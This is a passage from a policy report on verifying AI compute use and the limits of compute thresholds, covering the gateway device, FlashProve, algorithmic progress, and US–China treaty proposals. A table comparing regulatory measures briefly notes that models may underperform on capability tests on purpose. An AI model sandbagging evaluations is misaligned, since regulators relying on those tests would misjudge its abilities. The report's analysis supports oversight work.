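A developer could pass every replay and still use part of its cluster for a second, undeclared run. Inspectors can look for unexplained chip-hours in the job logs, but an operator could exaggerate how long each job took. Baker and colleagues therefore propose calculating how long the declared work should have taken:

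chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best achievable utilisation)

Suppose the verifier believes that an excellent team could reach 50% utilisation on H100s. At that rate, Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take 21.3 million chip-hours. At the 41% that Meta reported, they would take about 26.0 million. The extra 4.7 million chip-hours would be enough for an undeclared run of about 8 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. This calculation therefore could not rule out an undeclared run, even if Meta had done nothing wrong.

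The verifier could assume a lower utilisation, but then a very efficient developer could hide work in the difference. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest developers reach the expected efficiency, with compensation if necessary. They warn that utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90% depending on the hardware and the job, so the verifier needs a separate estimate for each type of workload.

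A verifier could also use sensors to estimate the number of operations from power use, or to compare the pattern of power use over time with that of the same workload on a machine it controls. Neither is simple, because the power needed per operation depends on the type of calculation, the movement of data, the cooling and the weather. Meta noticed that Llama's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. To keep the margin of error small, the verifier might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

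The same percentage error also matters more as data centres grow, because 1% of Colossus 2 is already close to the size of Meta's whole Llama cluster.

A simpler method is workload classification, in which software uses power or network measurements to classify chips' activity as training or inference. Baker and colleagues regard it as a supplement because it is too coarse to separate a permitted training run from a forbidden one. Scher and Thiergart warn that operators could also disguise training as inference. There appear to be no public accuracy figures for classifiers tested against operators trying to mislead them, and high accuracy on cooperative operators would be a poor guide to that case.

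### Recording traffic at the outside link

Network taps between the chips could capture the corrections they exchange during training. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to keep only random samples or analyse the data immediately. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to confirm from this data that a cluster ran only the declared program.

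Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording the traffic between the cluster and the outside world instead. Their Secure Gateway Device would intercept every connection, normally just inside the point where the operator removes the encryption used on the internet. All traffic in both directions would pass through it:

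1. The device rewrites the parts of each packet that serve only for addressing and control, and evens out the timing, because either could carry a hidden message.
2. It calculates a hash of the packet's contents, such as a customer's question or the model's answer, and sends the hash to the verifier. The operator stores the contents.
3. The verifier later picks hashes at random and asks for the matching contents.
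4. The operator sends these to a secure facility, which reruns the declared model and checks that it gives the recorded output. The verifier learns the result of the check without seeing the contents.

The device is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of an undeclared workload out of the building unnoticed, though it does not directly prevent the workload itself. Stopping the results from leaving is useful because a secretly trained model has to leave the cluster before anyone can run it elsewhere. But even a narrow hidden channel would be serious, because at one megabit per second it could carry out the parameters of a model as large as Llama in 75 days.

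Rival states would have trouble agreeing on a processor to calculate the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique able to show that a highly capable adversary had not tampered with a chip. Their design avoids the problem by letting each side check the other's equipment. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without electronics, sends one copy of the hashes to the verifier and another to the operator. The operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. An optical isolator prevents the operator from interfering with the verifier's copy. When the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute through a coin-flip protocol, so neither can choose the outcome.

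The number of checks needed does not depend on the amount of traffic. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999^3,200). Storage, however, grows with traffic. Chatbots often send each token in a separate message with about 200 bytes of packaging, so a service that produced a trillion tokens a day would have to store about 200 terabytes a day for as long as the agreement required.

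The device is so far a schematic design with no test results. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would work only if guards and sensors ruled out any other cable or radio link, and if the secure facility could replay outputs despite rounding differences. The design focuses on services that answer customers. The operator could still hide information in the inputs, because users write free text that the device can't standardise.

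### A system for states that distrust each other

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, combines network taps with secure facilities for analysing the records. Its principle is to "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". The draft assumes the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies, and the verifier is a rival government that would steal the prover's secrets if it could.

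The draft proposes collecting much finer evidence than a total count of operations. The aim is to identify every forward pass, meaning each time the chips run data through a model. This detail matters because a treaty might allow only approved models or forbid certain uses of them, and neither the total compute nor the split between training and inference would reveal a violation. An operator might have to show which model produced a particular answer, when, and on which hardware.

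The equipment would have to fit existing data centres and be ready within weeks or months. The draft says it should cost no more than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and preferably no more than 1%. At a site as expensive as Stargate Abilene, 1% could still be as much as $320 million.

Detection doesn't have to be perfect if the prover wants to keep its cheating secret. The draft treats cheating as deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught is greater than the expected gain. If the chance is 50%, a penalty of more than twice the gain is enough. A state that wants to hide its cheating also can't switch off the monitors, because the verifier would notice that hashes had stopped arriving.

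This reasoning assumes that the verifier can tell cheating from a fault, which the draft acknowledges is difficult. A hash may fail to match because of fraud, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If the verifier accepted every technical excuse, the threat of detection would no longer deter cheating, but treating every fault as a violation could destroy the agreement. The draft recommends testing the system to learn its typical errors and agreeing in advance on how to investigate anomalies. It does not yet provide a procedure for such investigations, and it calls its own threat analysis underdeveloped.

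The system would also need constant physical security. The verifier would have to monitor who enters the building, the wiring of the taps and any suspicious radio or sound signals. The draft does not rely solely on seals or signatures from chips.

### Proving a single answer with FlashProve

Replay requires running the model again. FlashProve, which Anthropic published on 2 November 2026, instead produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model gave a particular answer. Anthropic built it with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

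The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's parameters. After answering a request, it generates a proof called a zkSNARK, which is short, quick to check and reveals nothing about the parameters. Anyone with the fingerprint, the request and the answer can check the proof on an ordinary processor. The check fails if the answer did not come from the model with that fingerprint.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token.

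| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the model | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Generating proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Computing cost compared with normal processing | About 72 times, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

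The comparison is with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* specifies that the comparison covers prompt processing, so the ratio could differ for a chatbot that spends most of its time writing long answers.

FlashProve is much faster than at least one earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports from Anthropic's paper. At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. The company Attestable claims between 53 and 77 tokens per second with a different model, but has not published its code.

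Proving every answer would be far too expensive for a commercial service, but sampling could make the method affordable. If a verifier demanded proofs for 3,200 random requests of 1,024 tokens each, one H100 could generate them in about eight hours, and a single 24-thread processor could check them in about 15 hours. A sample of that size would give a 96% chance of catching a provider that used the wrong model for 0.1% of its requests. The low-trust draft treats such proofs as a possible replacement for its secure facilities once the technology matures.

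The main obstacle is that FlashProve does not cover the way companies normally run their models. It proves the result of a version that uses whole-number arithmetic and selects its output by a fixed rule, while most services use floating-point arithmetic and some randomness. Anthropic checked 192 answers generated with ordinary floating-point arithmetic against the whole-number version, and every answer contained at least one token that was not the whole-number version's top choice. A provider would have to change how it serves the model, or the verifier would have to allow deviations and accept a weaker guarantee.

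FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than a long conversation contains, and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It conceals the parameters but not the model's architecture, and the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the parameters. Anthropic used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol's security properties. The fast verifier has no such guarantee, although it agreed with the slower Lean version on every test proof. Ticong reports that Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plan to use it in its commercial Claude services.

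FlashProve proves inference, not training, so a valid proof does not show how the developer trained the model, how much compute it used or what its other chips were doing. Proving training would also take much more compute. Even if the overhead were the same as for inference, proving every step of a run like Llama's would occupy that run's chips for more than 13 years. The method could, however, support a rule that providers may serve only approved models, which is one of the uses Anthropic suggests.

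### How close the methods are to use

Developers could begin committing to their training records now, since they already save checkpoints and calculating hashes needs only ordinary software. A regulator could require them to keep the files even before anyone builds a trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues point out that verifiers could examine stored programs later with better methods, so the prospect of a future check might deter cheating today. Confidential evaluations are also possible on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute has used security features in existing chips to run a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Providers can also install Activation-DiFR, since its code is public and works with vLLM.

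These tools are more useful to a domestic regulator than to a rival state. A regulator that trusts the chip maker and the cloud provider can rely on their hardware and records to check a developer. Between rival states, the verifier has to assume that all three are working together, and existing chips are probably not secure enough for that.

FlashProve is a working prototype, and training replay has worked in a few experiments. The gateway device, the low-trust system and taps that could analyse all the traffic between chips exist only as designs. Trusted clusters are also only a proposal. They may need less new technology than the taps, but the two sides would have to agree on the building, the machines and what information may leave.

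The field has few people and little money. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people attended a workshop on verifying AI treaties, which he calls the first of its type. A broader workshop in May 2026, on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems, attracted more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024. They also list between $2 million and $10 million that funders announced in 2025 for controls built into hardware, only some of which are for verification. Even the higher total is less than 0.05% of the cost of Stargate Abilene.

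Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting the systems first, then inviting the world's best security experts to attack them, and only then mass-producing the equipment. As far as is publicly known, no pilots have begun for training runs.

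## What a limit on training compute does not control

If inspectors knew of every AI chip and could confirm every workload, a government could perfectly enforce a cap of, for example, 10^25 operations per training run. AI models would still keep improving, because developers learn to train better models with the same number of operations. They can also improve a finished model with little or no training compute.

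### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Better model designs, training methods and data lower the compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Anson Ho and other researchers estimated in 2024 that the requirement falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which most writers round to 3. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability and related it to training compute:

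capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this formula, k is the gain from extra compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the algorithms. k averaged 0.168 across three families of Llama models, each with its own recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 a year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

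The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on few model families. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates between 3 and 60.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (1 ÷ log₁₀ 3). At 6x a year, this takes about 1.3 years. Suppose governments capped training runs at 10^25 operations because they feared what a model trained with 10^26 could do. Developers who stayed under the cap would reach that capability in about 2.1 years at the slower rate, or 1.3 at the faster one. The table shows the compute needed for the same capability over a longer period, and the number of H100s needed to train the model in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

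| Years from now | Compute needed at 3x a year | H100s | Compute needed at 6x a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 32,500 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 32,500 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,800 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

Governments could keep lowering the cap, but each cut would make hidden sites harder to find. Satellite images can reliably detect only sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and even if the compute needed shrinks by only 3x a year, the training run in this example falls to that size in about a year. *The Closing Window* concludes that if the trend continued, compute-based governance would probably become infeasible eventually, for example once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

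In the same data, frontier models have gained about 0.55 points a year on Ho and colleagues' scale. With training compute held constant, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 points a year, though the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. On these estimates, freezing training compute would roughly halve the speed of progress if algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

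Algorithms might not keep improving at that rate, because researchers need chips to test new ideas. Some ideas also pay off mainly in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with scale. One was the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Developers' compute budgets grew about fourfold a year, so part of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may have come from using the same algorithms at larger scale. If so, a cap would loosen more slowly than the table suggests. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their formula assumes the same rate of progress at every scale because they lacked the data to test this.

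*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI (2025), lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute needed to develop each. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, or little more than a day on one H100. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they only made the same calculation run faster. Some of these still required many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

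About half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett counted would have been possible even if no researcher could use more than eight H100s, or more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His count leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and work that companies kept secret, so the true requirements may be higher. But researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully. The compute used to develop new methods has grown by about 2.5x a year. If this continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 operations, and limits near that level might begin to slow research.

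A cap on each training run would hardly affect research that relies on small experiments, because a developer could run thousands of them, each far below the cap. Only a limit on the developer's total compute would restrict this research, and that limit would have to be very low.

### Post-training

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest case of a better model from a smaller training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone if compute had kept growing a hundredfold per generation.

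Epoch AI explains the drop with an illustrative calculation. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training, and new reinforcement learning methods then let OpenAI match its overall performance with about $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, about $500 million for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, imply a price of about $100 million per 10^26 FLOP. At that price, the first model would take about 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the second about 2 × 10^25, so the second would fall below the Californian threshold despite matching the first. OpenAI has published no figures for either model.

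A cap that counts post-training, as the EU's threshold does, still covers this work, but it allows a more capable model than it did before. Part of the gain may be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. It argued in September 2025 that they could not do so for much more than another year, because post-training would soon take up a large share of the compute budget. Additional post-training would then use up a cap as quickly as additional pretraining does. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there appears to be no public figure for its training compute to test the forecast against.

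The total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, probably rose. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025. This growth would have counted toward a limit on the company's total compute, but not toward a limit on the final training run, where compute fell.

### Heavier use of inference

A developer or user can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute on each problem. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning, or it may produce many answers and a program then picks the best. This compute does not count towards a cap on training compute because it is not used for training.

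Running a model also takes very little compute compared with training it. Llama 3.1 405B needs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a million tokens of reasoning about a single problem take about 8 × 10^17 operations, less than a ten-millionth of the EU threshold.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that using more compute for inference could make a model below a training-compute threshold as powerful as one above it. Performance eventually levels off as inference compute increases, and a model of GPT-4's level might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. But new training methods can raise the point at which performance levels off, and the essay cites test results in which performance was still rising after a 10,000-fold increase.

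A limit on inference could in principle cover this gap, but it would have to depend on how people use a model, which can change from one request to the next. A limit on an operator's total inference would mostly restrict ordinary customer service, since a company answering a billion simple questions may use far more compute than one working on a few dangerous problems. The cost of heavy inference offers some protection, because an operator has to pay it again for every problem, while training costs the same however often the model is used.

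### Learning from other models, and models that already exist

A distilled model can be nearly as capable as its larger teacher while staying below 10^25 FLOP, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out. A cap on all new training would eventually limit distillation, because nobody could train a larger teacher. But anyone with access to existing teachers could still distil new models from them.

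A limit on total compute would count the teacher model's work if the developer generates the training data on its own chips, because that uses up its own allowance. A developer that buys answers from another company looks like an ordinary customer, and only a limit on what each customer may buy would restrict it.

A training cap does not affect models that already exist. If their developer has published the parameters, people can copy them, run them and train them further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the compute usually needed for fine-tuning, a short period of further training for a particular purpose, at less than 1% of that used in pretraining. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, 1% is 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 120 H100s running for 90 days, which is slightly more than the hundred chips that fit into a 12-metre container.

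Running a published model can take even less compute. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier on several tests, according to *Epoch AI’s top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Tests like these may overstate how useful the small models are in practice. Still, nobody could realistically enforce a limit on total compute or on inference for a single chip in a home, so a cap can only affect models that developers have not yet trained or released.

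### When AI systems do the research

A cap on training depends on a clear distinction between developing a model and using it, which breaks down when a developer uses models to improve their successors. Thousands of copies can write code, propose experiments and analyse the results, all of which is inference. 10,000 H100s running such copies for a year at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is more than the Californian threshold, but none of it would count towards a cap on training runs.

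Automated research could also weaken a fixed compute cap faster. Scher and Thiergart note that algorithmic progress comes mostly from ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may learn to do relatively early. If automation doubled the pace, a threefold annual gain in efficiency would become ninefold, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold in about one year instead of two. Copies of an AI system would still need chips for their experiments, so research might not speed up in proportion to the number of copies.

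A limit on a developer's total compute would cover both the copies and their experiments. A limit on inference would also cover the copies, but it could not restrict them without also restricting customer service.

Fist, Khan and colleagues propose thresholds for automated research itself in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The recommendations come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Its experts are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, and they want the government to prepare now by collecting information. The original FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports on the catastrophic risks of models that a company uses internally. The AI Incident Reporting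 Act would cover internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research. Both bills rely on companies' reports rather than on outsiders measuring compute.

### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

These gaps bear on an older dispute about whether training compute indicates danger well enough to be used in law. Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, made the main case against using it. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

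In "On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy", Sara Hooker argues that small models increasingly outperform large ones. Llama 3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters to Llama's 8 billion. Between 2022 and 2024, the average score of the best small models on a public leaderboard rose from 39% to 77%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares the models' sizes, not their training compute. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. The Llama run therefore took roughly a fifth of Falcon's compute, although the model has only about a twenty-second of the parameters.

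Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. To choose a threshold for a particular danger, a regulator has to know how much compute produces that danger. Scaling laws forecast how well a model predicts text, but they are much less reliable for specific abilities, and many are based on fewer than 100 models. Hooker found that none of them justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Biden's order, for example, set a threshold of 10^23 for biological models. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six without any clear sign of greater danger, and a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total.

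Hooker also objects that the rules count the compute for a single model, while real products often combine several models with search engines and other tools. She complained too that no law explained how to count operations, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines have since addressed much of that complaint in the EU.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk, but none of these links is exact. They defend thresholds as a first filter. A model above the threshold gets a closer look, and the results determine which safeguards its developer needs. American environmental regulators similarly check first whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carry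 out a full risk assessment only if it does.

Heim and Koessler compare eleven possible measures. They rate training compute's link to risk as only medium, below that of capability tests. But training compute is the only measure on their list that is easy to calculate, hard to evade, easy for outsiders to verify and available before training starts. In their view, Hooker overlooks that a threshold is meant to be a filter. If it catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork and tests.

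Using compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. It is a poor answer to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, because models below the threshold never get that scrutiny. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, also treats compute as a trigger, but Heim co-wrote it, so it is not independent support.

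The two sides rely on the same estimate, that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Hooker concludes that compute thresholds leave out too much, while Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should include a safety margin of about a factor of ten when they set the threshold.

A cap on training compute is harder to defend than a threshold that only selects models for closer scrutiny. A cap uses compute to decide what a developer may do, and Heim and Koessler would base that decision on better evidence. They do allow precautionary safeguards based on compute, provided that regulators can lift them if a model turns out to be safe. Regulators cannot make that correction under a cap, because models above it are never trained and so cannot be tested.

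### The dispute after the models of 2025 and 2026

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. The use of reinforcement learning in models released since 2024 has made that advice obsolete, and the EU's decision to count post-training looks better. Heim and Koessler also expected that post-training would not let a model catch up with others trained on orders of magnitude more compute. GPT-5 does not quite refute this, because Epoch AI estimated a tenfold saving in compute, which is only one order of magnitude.

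Frontier language models are no longer consistently those trained with the most compute. They had been when GPT-4 was the leading model, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds on that ground. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, below OpenAI's much smaller o1-mini at 2.16 and well below GPT-5 at 2.65. Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 both score 2.51, yet Epoch AI estimates that o3 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, which probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By that estimate, o3 would have used at most an eighth as much as Grok 4. Several of these scores were achieved with the model reasoning at length, so they also support Hooker's warning about inference.

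A threshold of 10^25 FLOP can also miss a reasoning model. DeepSeek's R1-0528, from May 2025, has 37 billion active parameters, and the company pretrained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

Hooker's complaint that the thresholds applied to almost no existing model is also out of date. Dozens of models now exceed 10^25, and Grok 4 is well above 10^26. Within a single family, such as Llama, more compute still produces better models. Frontier companies also still train very large models, so thresholds identify most of the developers a regulator would want to watch, but they have become a poor guide to which of those developers' models is the most capable. There are too few public figures on the leading models of 2026 to test either position properly.

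### What else a law could measure

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts as the field changes. Regulators would rank each year's models on several measures, including compute and tests for specific dangers, and examine the top 5–10%. The EU similarly defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60% of the median. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also recommends dynamic thresholds, though the company develops models and has an interest in the rules.

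A threshold that moved to cover only the top 10% of models by training compute would keep the regulator's workload manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. But a developer could not know before training whether its model would end up in the top 10%. A moving threshold also would not work as a cap, because it would rise whenever developers trained larger models.

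| Basis for the rule | Known before training? | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | No | Catches small, distilled and heavily post-trained models | Developers or models can underperform on purpose |
| Effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) | No | Allows for algorithmic progress | No agreed way to measure it |
| Cost of a training run | Yes | Spares small developers | Loosens as computing gets cheaper |
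| Size or spending of a company | Yes | Covers experiments and internal use | Misses small companies with capable models |
| A developer's total compute | Yes | Covers experiments, post-training and inference | Also restricts harmless work |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, and Heim and Koessler would use them as the second stage after a compute threshold. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can hardly prove its absence, because small changes in the question can change the result. Tests also come too late to prevent a dangerous model from being trained.

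California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 operations at about $70 million that year, so the cost test was stricter. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power per dollar grows by 1.3x a year. At that rate, $100 million would buy almost four times as many operations after five years, before counting any gains from better algorithms. A test based on a company's yearly research spending would not go out of date as easily, and it would have captured the rise in OpenAI's spending while the final training run shrank.

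A limit on total compute would cover more of the gaps than any other measure. Barnett describes two versions. One limits how much hardware each developer or researcher may own and use. The other gives them a budget of operations, for example 10^21 a month, which is about what a single H100 can perform. A budget that small might slow algorithmic research, but it would also end almost all other work with large models.

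A looser budget is hard to set for a company that also uses its chips to serve customers. A company with a million H100s can perform 10^26 operations in about three days, and most of that work may be harmless services. If the budget included those services, it would have to be large enough to fit many frontier training runs. If it excluded them, the company would have an incentive to label its research as work for customers, and inspectors would need to verify workloads precisely enough to tell the two apart.

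## Enforcing a limit between rival states

A government can require its own companies to report large training runs without other countries' agreement, but if it imposed a cap or pause alone, developers abroad could carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses, but most frontier development takes place in these two countries, so no cap could work without them.

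Before restricting its own companies, each government would want to know where the other's chips were, how many new ones the other's factories were making, and what the other's large clusters were computing. It would also want to learn of a violation early enough to respond.

No agreement of this kind exists. The two most detailed proposals are a draft treaty from MIRI, the research institute where Rahman and Barnett work, and Plan A, a scenario by a group of forecasters. Both assume that each side will cheat if it can.

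### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can make it safe. They think this could take decades. Their draft sets these limits:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports the run in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
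| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times as much compute as the ban allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly if anyone could predict them before training.

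Suppose a Chinese university wants to train a translation model with 5 × 10^22 operations. It first gives the agreement's technical body its training code, data and a compute estimate. Inspectors representing the United States and China go to the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both must give written approval, and either can demand changes. They may not take data or storage devices away. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

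Every cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own one. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on one job. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register with locations and serial numbers, which it would then update at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

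At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need five years to reach the 10^24 FLOP ban, so a single unregistered cluster is of little use for breaking it. The same cluster could pass the 10^22 FLOP monitoring threshold in 18 days and the limit on further training in about six months. The registration rule therefore protects much less against someone improving an existing open model than against someone training a new one.

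The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other states. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, the home of TSMC, accept inspections without signing the agreement. Taiwan already accepts inspections of its nuclear facilities on this basis, under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

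The draft also restricts research. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today will take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or weakens verification. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and they would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The ban is probably the hardest part to verify, since researchers can develop ideas without a large facility that others could detect.

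They acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also acknowledge that there is no political will for it, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a world in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises the bargain in *Introducing Plan A*: the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them all into "whitesites", data centres that each side can audit.

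*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes an agreement between two countries that would begin with each declaring its computing infrastructure and pausing all new training while they negotiate. They would probably verify the pause by checking that chips are doing only inference. Training would resume in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries would raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause again, when systems are about as able as the most brilliant people, and use these systems to work on safety.

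*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* sets out rules for industry. Chip factories, the companies that buy from them and the data centres that house the chips would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell the chips. Data centres that train models would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database and let someone verify that they ran the code they claimed to run. Eventually, software in the chips would let either government halt them at any time.

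The halt function is meant to make cooperation reversible. If the agreement collapsed after ten years of joint growth, both sides would have far more computing power than at the start and could race faster. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary by the organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that each side could destroy the computing power the other had built under the deal. It could do this with a switch, or by bombing the data centres, which would be in third countries, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The idea is that bombing a data centre in Mongolia would be less likely to start a world war than bombing one in Texas. This seems to underestimate how strongly Mongolia might object.

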